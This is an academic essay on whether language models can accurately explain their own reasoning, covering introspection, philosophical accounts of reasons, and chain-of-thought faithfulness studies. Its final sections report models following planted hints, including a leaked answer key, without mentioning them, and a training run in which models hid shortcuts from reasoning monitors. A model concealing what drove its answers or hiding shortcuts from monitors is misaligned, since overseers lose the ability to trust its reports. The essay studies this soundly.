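Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this account lightweight because it doesn't require the direct and private view of one's own mind that many philosophers associate with introspection. It is neutral about consciousness. It also lets the causal process run through text that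 the model has written, so an accurate report such as "I was unsure" would count even if the model based it on that text.

Comșa and Shanahan's first example fails even this test. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

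Comșa and Shanahan's other example is about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and use it to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They count these reports as introspective because the setting affected the sentence and the model inferred the setting from the sentence. They don't claim that models usually get the answer right.

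Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes up. The man correctly concludes that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but intuitively he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues would call a process introspection only if it reveals internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

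They also repeated the temperature test on four newer models. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the temperature really was. The models were no better at judging their own sentences than at judging one another's.

Temperature was a poor choice of example because the program uses it only at the last step, when it turns the network's scores into probabilities and picks a token. The network can therefore find signs of it only in the text, so a failure to detect it is weak evidence about states that the network does represent. Two of the critics, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), have since accepted that models can introspect in another way, by detecting that something has disturbed their processing, though they often can't identify what.

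### Li's plan to train models as their own interpreters

Belinda Li, who works on interpreting language models, sees introspection as an ability to build into them. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2026) imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Finding out why it chose that diagnosis currently takes specialised tools, which researchers mostly apply to models much smaller than those in everyday use. Li would like the doctor to be able to ask the model. If the model tends to agree with whatever diagnosis the user suggests, it should say that the suggestion influenced it.

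*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the goal of AI that explains its own reasoning back to MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s. Such a program can display the rule it has just applied. A language model has no explicit rule to display, so Li proposes training it to give descriptions of itself that match what it does. The match should be causal, so if developers retrain the model to ignore users' suggestions, its description of itself should change too. The model should also describe itself better than another model with the same resources could, given access to its inputs and outputs.

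Li expects models to have this advantage because they can draw on all their own computations and reuse the mechanisms they already use to process language. An outside model has only what researchers give it and must learn to translate that. The evidence so far is mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found such an advantage, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none in models trained to predict how their answers would change.

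Li is less strict than Lindsey about internality, and allows a model to write some text while it introspects, provided that another model couldn't reach the same explanation from that text alone. This seems sensible given the restriction on attention, because a result that appears only in the last layers can return to the first layer as a written token.

Li acknowledges two problems with the plan. Training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it has learned may stop being true. A model can also get many explanations right without any introspection, since anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

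Li also wants a model's descriptions of itself to influence its behavior, so that training a model to say it ignores users' suggestions would make it ignore them. This could make models more predictable. But a doctor who reads such a statement learns how the model will behave from now on, which may not be how it reached yesterday's diagnosis.

### Is it really introspection?

*Missing the Subject*, a philosophical critique of the lightweight account, argues first that models contain no one who could introspect. Introspection takes time, and whoever reports a mental state must be the one who had it. The paper cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that different data centres may process different steps of a conversation. On this view, only a written record connects the steps, and that isn't enough to make a lasting subject. A model that reports its doubts is then like a character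 in a novel who keeps an introspective diary but doesn't exist and so can't introspect.

Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. They concede that a model could take over another model's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start. To limit the problem, they asked the model for the sentence and the judgement in a single response, which they treat as one operation by one entity.

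Defenders can also reply that later steps can draw on the internal results of earlier ones, which are stored as keys and values. If a data centre recomputes those results from the transcript, however, a critic can say that the text connects the steps after all. This dispute matters a great deal for whether a model has self-knowledge, but less for finding out why the model said "Canberra", because the report could depend on the earlier computation even if there is no lasting subject.

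*Missing the Subject* also objects to the kind of information that models use. A woman who feels hungry may be wrong about the feeling, but she can't sensibly wonder whether it is she or someone else who seems hungry. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and many consider it essential to introspection. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants lacks this immunity, because it could judge anyone's sentence in the same way. Similarly, someone who rereads a muddled paragraph can infer that its writer was anxious, whether or not she wrote it herself.

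This seems right about the temperature example. Comșa and Shanahan's account has precedents, including Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves. But relying on that reply concedes most of the sceptic's claim that a model's explanations are no better than an informed outsider's. Defenders have a stronger case if they drop the temperature example and look for reports that depend on states the text doesn't reveal, as Lindsey and Li do.

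The last objection is that the lightweight notion is too weak. It targets a related definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who say that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. The counterexample is a smart heating system, which monitors every room, adjusts the temperature and sends updates to the owner's phone, but doesn't introspect.

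Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat's states aren't mental. *Missing the Subject* answers that their definition doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the process could be the same whether or not the states are mental. By that definition, a man could introspect by checking thermostat readings on his phone, if they happened to track his moods closely enough.

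That is a good reason not to treat lightweight introspection as a sign of consciousness, but it hardly weakens the reports as explanations. The owner can trust the message about the bedroom because the bedroom's temperature causes it. Similarly, a model's report of its reasons would be useful if those reasons caused the report.

### What access to a computation could explain

If this view is right, a model could say something informative about why it concludes that the embassy is in Canberra. While producing the answer, the network may have represented the unwritten step that embassies are in capitals, much as it represented Texas when it inferred Austin from Dallas. The keys and values from that computation would still be available, so the model could use them to report that step.

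The model has much less information to draw on if the user asks why it believes that Canberra is the capital. That belief comes from its weights. Attention reads activations from the current conversation, and these include none from when the model was trained on pages about Canberra. The model might still be able to report how confident it was, or that it didn't use the travel guide the user had pasted in.

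A model can sometimes report what training has taught it. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model that came to describe its characters' preferences accurately, although its training examples never stated them. But it was not describing the examples it had learned them from. To explain how it came to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model would need information about its training, and even perfect access to its current activations would not by itself provide that.

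## The view that giving reasons is a commitment, not a report of causes

Sceptics and defenders of introspection both judge a stated reason as a report of what happened inside the speaker. On the third view, this is the wrong standard even for many of the reasons people give. When the woman in Sydney says Canberra must be the capital because the federal parliament sits there, she is offering a reason she is willing to defend, and ought to drop or qualify if the visitor shows her it is a bad one, but she may not be describing anything in her past.

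If giving a reason is a commitment rather than a report of causes, a model's ignorance of its own training matters less. It may still be able to give a reason for believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia and stand by it.

### Finding out what one believes by looking at the world

The view grew out of the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation about how people know their own beliefs. If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he attends to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be one. He thinks about armies and alliances, not about himself. Philosophers call this transparency, because he looks through the question about his mind to a question about the world.

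Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains transparency by separating two ways of asking "what do I believe?" A person can look for evidence about herself, as a biographer would, or she can try to make up her mind by considering what is true. Transparency holds only for the second, and only if she can see the belief as up to her. It fails for a man who stays afraid although he sees no danger, because he won't discover his fear by asking whether there is any.

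Moran thinks that people speak with authority about their beliefs because they answer for them, not because they observe them especially well. Suppose a man bets on a horse. An onlooker can explain the bet by citing the man's belief that the horse will win, whether or not that belief is true. The man himself can't set aside whether it is true, because from his standpoint what favours the bet is that the horse will win. Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* reports that Matthew Boyle, who defends a similar position, would respond to someone who works out her own beliefs from evidence by asking to speak to the believer, not her biographer.

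In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), a debate with Boyle, Alex Byrne accepts transparency but gives a more deflationary account of it. He thinks people infer "I believe that it's raining" from "it's raining". This is bad logic, since the weather isn't evidence of what anyone believes. But whoever draws the inference already believes the premise, so the conclusion is true even if it isn't raining. Byrne also objects that Moran relies on too few examples. People often have nothing to make up their minds about, as when they recall that Obama was born in Hawaii. Boyle resists confining the mind's activity to moments of deliberation. In *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason*, he suggests that a rational creature's beliefs are "acts of reason", however long it has held them.

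Byrne's version would suit a language model well because it requires no introspection. To answer "do you think Canberra is the capital of Australia?", the model only has to work out whether Canberra is the capital and put "I think" in front of the answer. However, Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. The risk is small for someone who has known about Canberra since school, but larger for a model that would have given the opposite answer if the question had been worded slightly differently. Such a model's "I think so" might describe an answer it has just produced rather than a claim it relies on across contexts.

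### From what one believes to why

Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, extends transparency from what people believe to why they believe it. When a woman who expects rain is asked why, she finds her motivating reason by looking for a normative one. She considers what good reasons there are for expecting rain, thinks of the grey clouds, and gives them as her reason.

Keeling prefers this account to one based on a remark of Boyle's, on which the woman would reconsider whether it will rain and take her reason from this new reasoning. If people did that, they would sometimes change their minds and reply that they don't believe it after all, which rarely happens. They would also often reply only "yes, it will", which doesn't explain why they believe it.

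Keeling argues that when someone searches for good reasons for her belief, she can find the one she actually relies on because it tends to come to mind first. She may have used it consciously when she formed the belief, and she probably considers it weighty. A consideration that already influences her thinking should also be easier to recall. Keeling presents these as empirical claims and allows that the method sometimes fails.

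The method finds a person's current reason rather than her original one. A man might say he doesn't know why he believes that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. On Keeling's account, he has forgotten his first evidence but still has a reason, which is his memory of having had evidence. The woman in Sydney could also say that she remembers having had evidence about Canberra. This seems a perfectly good answer to "why do you believe that?", although it gives the visitor little to check.

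The method works less well when a better reason is available than the one that moved the believer. If the woman looks for good reasons to believe that Canberra is the capital, she may well think of the parliament, although she had held the belief for decades before she thought of that argument. The method does even worse with Gael, who thinks a bridge is dangerous because he is afraid of heights. He will look for something wrong with the bridge, notice some rust and sincerely cite it. His search can't turn up his fear, because he doesn't regard it as evidence about bridges. Keeling accepts that people have no special access to causes of this kind, and claims such access only for motivating reasons.

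The philosopher Quassim Cassam thinks this concedes too much. His example is Oliver, a gullible man who believes that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. Oliver can recite his reasons, but it is his gullibility that explains why such poor arguments appeal to him. Keeling replies that a shallow explanation is still an explanation. That seems right, but the kind of explanation Cassam describes may be what a chatbot's user most wants. If the chatbot agrees with her theory and lists some evidence, the more useful explanation may be that its training made it agreeable.

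Keeling's case for reliability also depends on facts about human memory and attention that may not hold for models. The reason a model produces most readily may be the one people give most often in its training data. In the addition example, the most available justification for 95 was the schoolbook method, which Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't used. A model can follow Keeling's method and produce excellent normative reasons, but these are also its motivating reasons only if the considerations it finds in support of an answer are the ones that led to it.

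### What it takes to infer something

A related dispute is about what it means to conclude something. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, imagines waking up, remembering that it rained last night, and concluding that the streets are wet, because rain makes them wet. The earlier thoughts cause the conclusion but, as with basing, causation isn't enough. A depressive's thought that he is having fun may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. To infer, the thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition.

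The condition explains why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the theorem follows from them, she can't see them as supporting it until she works through a proof. Boghossian applies the condition to conscious, voluntary reasoning, not to the mind's quick, automatic processes.

Boghossian also rejects the idea that some claims are a person's reasons because she would cite them if asked. He agrees that her readiness to cite a claim may be very good evidence that it was her reason. But to be her reason, the claim must have helped bring about her conclusion, and her readiness to cite it later can't make that true. This limits the idea that reasons are commitments, because defending an argument doesn't make it the one that persuaded you.

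McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *Against the Taking Condition* that Boghossian asks too much of reasoners. A child playing hide-and-seek sees her friend's bicycle by a tree, thinks he wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and concludes that he must be behind the hedge. She seems to be reasoning, but she may have no concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian's requirement may also lead to a regress. If "these premises support this conclusion" is a further premise, she must also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end.

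McHugh and Way distinguish the Taking Condition from the weaker claim that inferring commits a thinker to taking her premises to support her conclusion, whether or not she has any view on the matter. Believing something likewise commits a person to many of its logical consequences that she has never thought of. Someone who infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results, is making a mistake by her own standards. We can criticise her for this without supposing that a belief about horoscopes produced the inference.

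Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, require even less. They hold that the core of inference is a bare transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by a rule built into the thinker's cognitive architecture, and that the thinker needn't be disposed to endorse the step.

These accounts differ on whether the model that got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas made an inference. Boghossian would presumably say it didn't, since the experiment showed one internal pattern promoting another but no sign that the model took one claim to support the other. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the step could count as an inference if the patterns are sentence-like and a rule connects them. The experiment doesn't establish either condition, and a learned association between Texas and Austin might look much the same.

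If commitment is what matters, we should look for it in the rest of the conversation. For example, if the user explains that she meant the Dallas in Georgia, a model that is answerable for its premise should change its answer to Atlanta. Written reasoning makes such commitments easier to find because it states the supposed support, as when a model writes "embassies are in capitals, so it must be in Canberra." Boghossian would still ask whether the written reasoning played any part in producing the answer.

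### Confabulated reasons as justifications

Some philosophers use a similar idea to reinterpret the shoppers who chose stockings by position and praised their quality. Constantine Sandis accuses psychologists of confusing reasons with causes. In *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* (2015), he argues that people may be right about the considerations they act on and still not know why these struck them as reasons. A shopper might really have chosen a pair because it seemed sheerer, and it may have seemed sheerer because of its position. This is possible, but the pair must have seemed sheerer before the interviewer asked, and the shopper's explanation alone can't establish that.

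In *Confabulating Reasons* (2020), Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that confabulations are mostly arguments people offer to justify their attitudes. She rejects the assumption that the shopper is mainly telling a psychological story. On this account, "It's sheerer" is a poor argument for preferring one of four identical pairs, which is a different failing from misremembering a cause.

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, fit this account fairly well. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) discusses one in which participants rated their agreement with ethical statements. The experimenters secretly reversed some of the statements, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed view as their own. Asked to explain these views, people argued for them instead of saying,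 for example, that their parents had drilled the views into them. Participants who had originally accepted that an action could be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now said that no one should have to get hurt.

Keeling thinks people have an obligation to know their motivating reasons, and that they confabulate because they want to have met it, not only to justify themselves. She points out that people still invent reasons when experimenters assure them nobody will read what they write, so avoiding embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

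Keeling's view seems closer to how people ordinarily treat reasons. The shopper's answer offers a justification, but a listener will usually also take it to mean that sheerness mattered to her choice. If it didn't, he now believes something false about her, even if her argument is good. The same is true when a user asks a chatbot why it recommended one laptop over another.

### What a speaker takes on by giving a reason

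Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives the most developed account of assertions as commitments. Someone who asserts a claim undertakes to justify it if challenged and to accept what follows from it. Other people keep score of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. When the woman says that the embassy is in Canberra because embassies are in capitals, the visitor can hold her to the general claim and bring up The Hague as a counterexample. She then has to retract the claim or qualify it, for example by saying that embassies are *usually* in capitals.

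Brandom contrasts a person who calls something red with a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it hasn't made a claim, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that calling something red rules out calling it green. Current chatbots are far better than the parrot at saying what follows from a claim and what would count against it.

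It is less obvious that a chatbot can make commitments. On Brandom's account, a speaker's commitments depend partly on how others treat the speaker, so users could hold a chatbot to what it says regardless of how it works inside. But holding it to its words would have little point if that didn't affect what it said next.

### Do reasons regulate what people and machines do next?

People seem to act in line with the reasons they give, even invented ones. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters argues that people and AI systems are not equally opaque, and cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness studies. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. When they later chose between the same two faces again, they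 picked the one they had defended, so the explanations predicted the later choice well even though they were wrong about the first. In another study, false feedback about people's political views changed those views, and the change persisted a week later, especially among participants who had given reasons.

Peters explains this by the social role a speaker takes on. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will attract criticism if she soon hires someone equally inexperienced, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit her explanation. Peters also takes the rarity of such criticism as a sign that people's stated reasons are generally reliable. That rarity is weaker evidence than the experiments, because colleagues who see only a few of the recruiter's decisions won't notice most of her inconsistencies.

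In the AI systems that Peters has in mind, by contrast, one program makes the decisions and another explains them. The second program, such as the explanation tool LIME, varies the inputs, observes how the decisions change, and fits a simple model to the results. Suppose the first program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the second identifies age as the basis because ethnicity and age are correlated in the records. The second program has no influence on the first, so the explanation stays wrong until a person corrects it. Peters adds that forcing a complex system to follow a simple explanation would defeat the purpose, since it would probably make the system less accurate.

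In a chatbot, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation, and the explanation stays in the conversation, where it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. If a chatbot that screens job applications says it rejected the first applicant for lack of experience, it processes the second application with that sentence in its context. So Peters's argument that nothing connects the explanation to later decisions fails for these models, at least within a conversation. Whether the sentence influences the next decision is an empirical question.

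Three differences from the recruiter remain.

- Her commitment goes home with her. A chatbot's normally ends with the conversation, and the same model may be giving other users quite different reasons at the same moment. Developers can give it a memory, but then its consistency depends on what the memory keeps.
- She cares about looking inconsistent. A chatbot may have no such motive, although training could penalise inconsistency and have much the same effect.
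- She treats her own words differently from a stranger's. A chatbot might follow any reason that appears in its context, including one that a user has pasted in, and would then be suggestible more than committed.

Sticking to a stated reason isn't always good, either. The people who took on political views they had never held became more predictable, but they had no good reason for the change. A model that invents a bad reason for its first decision and then applies it consistently may do more harm than one that doesn't use it again.

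Peters describes another difference, which matters when the grounds for a belief are lost. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without being able to say why, because she has turned explicit rules into habits. Her teachers and colleagues once examined those rules, so her intuition has a respectable source even if she can't retrace it. Peters contrasts this with systems that find correlations in data largely on their own. The contrast is less sharp for chatbots, because they learn from textbooks and other people's arguments, and developers adjust them according to people's judgements. But developers may reward a good answer without checking the reasoning behind it.

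### Asking for justifications instead of explanations

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue on practical grounds for building systems that give reasons. If a person makes the final decision on a system's recommendation, she can be responsible for that decision only if she understands enough about the recommendation. They think reasons are particularly useful for this when she and the system disagree, since she can weigh its reasons against her own. That would be much harder to do with a list of numerical influences. Graff's objection, that such systems have no reasons of their own to report, applies here too.

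One response is to stop asking for the system's own reasons. In *Beyond Explainability*, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2022) argue that decisions by high-stakes systems should be justifiable and contestable. An explanation describes how a system reached a decision, whereas a justification shows that the decision is right by some standard outside the system, such as a law or a lending policy. People who think the decision is wrong should be able to contest it by that standard.

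Someone whose loan application has failed can sensibly ask what caused the decision. If the bank's rules require a certain income and she doesn't have it, the refusal may be justified whatever caused it. But the justification won't tell her whether the system would have refused a man with the same income. To answer that, someone has to find out what the decision depended on, and a system that readily gives justifications can make the question look settled.

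### A test for commitment

If stated reasons are commitments, they should bind what the speaker does next. To test this in a model, an experimenter could give it a case to decide, ask for its reason in half of the runs, and then present further cases to which that reason clearly applies. The other runs show how the model decides when it hasn't stated a reason.

| Later decisions fit the reason when the model hasn't stated it | Later decisions fit the reason when the model has stated it | Likely interpretation |
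|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The reason may already have guided the model |
| Rarely | Usually | Stating the reason changed what the model did |
| Rarely | Rarely | The reason neither described the model's decisions nor bound them |

The result in the middle row separates this view from the other two. A sceptic would count the stated reason as an invention, and a defender of introspection would count it as a failed report. On the commitment view, giving the reason still partly succeeds, because listeners can rely on it from then on. To rule out suggestibility, the experimenter should also run a version in which the user supplies the same reason, and check whether the model follows its own reasons more closely than other people's.

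A speaker who commits to a reason can still change her mind. If she meets a counterexample, she can honor the commitment by openly withdrawing the reason, but she can't keep asserting it and ignore it whenever it is inconvenient. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital because the parliament sits there, and the user replies that the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague, but Amsterdam is the capital. The model could say that parliaments usually sit in capitals but not always, or offer a better reason, such as the official documents that name Canberra. It can do either without knowing where it learned about Canberra. A model that accepts the Dutch case and then repeats its original argument unchanged to the same user was never committed to that argument.

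## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text may be the steps that led to the answer, or the model may have been going to give the same answer anyway. Someone who asks "why do you conclude that?" wants the steps. Researchers have been testing for the difference since 2023. They have found that the reasoning often doesn't change the answer when a question is easy for the model, but that on hard questions a model may follow its written reasoning even to a wrong answer.

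### Two routes from question to answer

Suppose a user asks which city the French embassy in Australia is in. The model writes "Embassies are in capitals, and the capital is Canberra", and then answers "Canberra". As the network computes the answer, its attention layers can read both the reasoning and the original question, so the question can influence the answer by two routes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, draw them as

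$$Z \to X \to Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z \to Y,$$

where $Z$ is the question, $X$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer. The first route runs through the text and the second bypasses it. In an ordinary model,

$$P(X, Y \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z, X),$$

so the answer can depend on both the question and the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the process faithful only if $P(Y \mid Z, X) = P(Y \mid X)$, which means that changing the question while keeping the reasoning would make no difference to the answer.

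That standard is demanding. People who solve a problem on paper usually look back at the question before writing down their answer, and nobody would call their written steps fake. It makes more sense to treat the standard as an ideal and measure how far a model falls short of it.

To push models towards the ideal, the team trained them on examples in which the answer followed the reasoning even when the question pointed elsewhere. They then blocked the model from attending to the question while it produced the answer. Across three models and four sets of questions, faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher than with the best competing method, and accuracy stayed competitive. The direct route from question to answer therefore seems to be partly a habit that training can change. However, the answer can still draw on information that the written reasoning doesn't state, because the network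 could attend to the question when it computed its stored values for the reasoning.

Researchers have four main ways of finding out which route a model uses, and each can miss something.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a suggested answer and, if the model switches to it, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Whether the reasoning includes a known cause of the answer | Whether the rest of the reasoning did any work |
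| Cutting the reasoning short | Deletes some or all of the text and asks for an answer | Whether the model could have answered without it | Whether the model did so this time |
| Inserted error | Changes one step and makes the model carry on from there | Whether the answer follows the text | Why the model wrote the original step |
| Reading the activations | Looks for internal patterns that predict or affect the answer | Influences that the text leaves out | Anything the experimenter didn't think to look for |

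### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first large set of tests that altered the reasoning text itself. They used a chatbot-style model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, cut each sample off after every sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from the remaining text. If the model already gave its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences hadn't changed the answer.

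On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without reasoning, so there was little room for improvement, but reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Reasoning can also influence an answer without improving it. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, accuracy fell from 71% to 66% when the model reasoned first.

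A model may also have used its written reasoning even if it gives the same answer when that reasoning is cut. In the Dallas example, a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut both led to "Austin". When two routes lead to the same answer, removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model was using it. Similarly, someone who adds up a restaurant bill on paper has used the paper even if she could have done the sum in her head.

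Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped only because a longer text gives the network more computation before it answers. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy. Replacing it with a paraphrase gave similar accuracy to the original, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing. For this model at least, the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

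Their other main test was to insert a mistake. In one problem, 30% of the inhabitants of an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the share with at least four is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the correct 7.2% was an option and slightly closer to 6%. The question still contained the original 24%, so this is a clear case of a model following its written reasoning.

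### Why difficulty matters

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested inserted errors on a larger scale. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model reached a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on those questions in brackets.

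| Model | School maths | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For the first two models, the text affects the answer more where the model is less competent. The comparison is imperfect because the maths errors were wrong numbers, while most of the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also put wrong numbers into a hard arithmetic task, where Gemma's answer followed the error 64.5% of the time, compared with only 3.9% in the easy maths cases. Even within the exam questions, which share a format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

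A model might also go wrong on hard problems for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Jia and Mu partly address this by reporting that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted wording than those that ignored the error. Their automatic labels also exaggerated the effect. On a random sample of the hard puzzles, two human annotators attributed a wrong answer to the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the labels. The human figures were 15% for the exam questions and zero for school maths, so the trend remains but is less steep.

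The DeepSeek model fits the pattern less well. Its developers had trained it on long worked reasoning, and it followed far fewer of the planted errors, apparently because it checked its work more. A right answer after a planted error may therefore mean that the model ignored the text, or that it processed the text and caught the error, for example by pointing out that the problem gave a 3 and not a 7. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell these apart. Among the cases with right answers, the share in which the model seemed to ignore the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the judging model.

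How difficult a question is depends on what the model already knows. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions about which they already had strong beliefs. A model that is certain about the French embassy will probably answer "Canberra" whatever reasoning it writes first. This may also be why Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning mattered less in larger models on most of their tasks, since the same questions are easier for a more capable model.

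Jia and Mu tested only small models, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to the leading ones. If the pattern holds, the written reasoning of today's best models is least likely to affect the answer on the everyday questions that most users ask, and most likely to affect it in long calculations and proofs. Jia and Mu see this as a problem for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, because the text is uninformative on easy tasks, and on hard ones the model follows an error before a monitor can step in. The second point seems too pessimistic, because a reader who spots the bad step can still reject the answer.

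### Hints that models use but don't mention

The other line of research also began in 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions. Some cues were suggestions from a supposed expert, and others were patterns in where the right answers appeared in earlier examples. The models gave the cued answers more often, but didn't mention the cues in their reasoning.

In April 2025, Anthropic published the best-known version of this test, which used models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the study and repeats it on a larger scale. The Anthropic team gave exam questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and planted one of six kinds of hint:

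- an opinion in favour of one answer
- an answer that the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern that marked one option
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- grading code that revealed the expected answer
- an answer from unauthorised access to the system

When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

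The disclosure rate is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint, with reasoning that acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hint}}.$$

Young put 498 questions to 12 openly available models, once without a hint and once with each of six similar hints that pointed to a wrong option. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 7,161 of those 10,276 runs, or 69.7%. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

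These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in the newer one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judging was more generous, or that the model had changed in the meantime. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference, as a second method of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6%.

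Differences between hints within the study are more informative. The models acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. Even this ranking depends on the scoring. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched similar responses for keywords and found that models mentioned the professor's opinion most openly. The two results are compatible if a model often writes that a professor favours B and then argues for B as though the opinion had played no part. A keyword search counts that as a mention, whereas Young's judge also required the reasoning to depend on the hint.

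Users often see less than the judge did, and those who read only the final answer can miss what influenced it most. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers.

Many leading models are harder for outsiders to test because their developers show only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the original reasoning still may have. Developers can read the original, but their own training can make it less informative. In the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning (training by reward) increased the use of some hints, but the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty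 for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Suppose the user adds that a professor thinks the French embassy is in Sydney. The model writes that Sydney is Australia's largest city and that many countries have offices there. It then answers "Sydney" without mentioning the professor.

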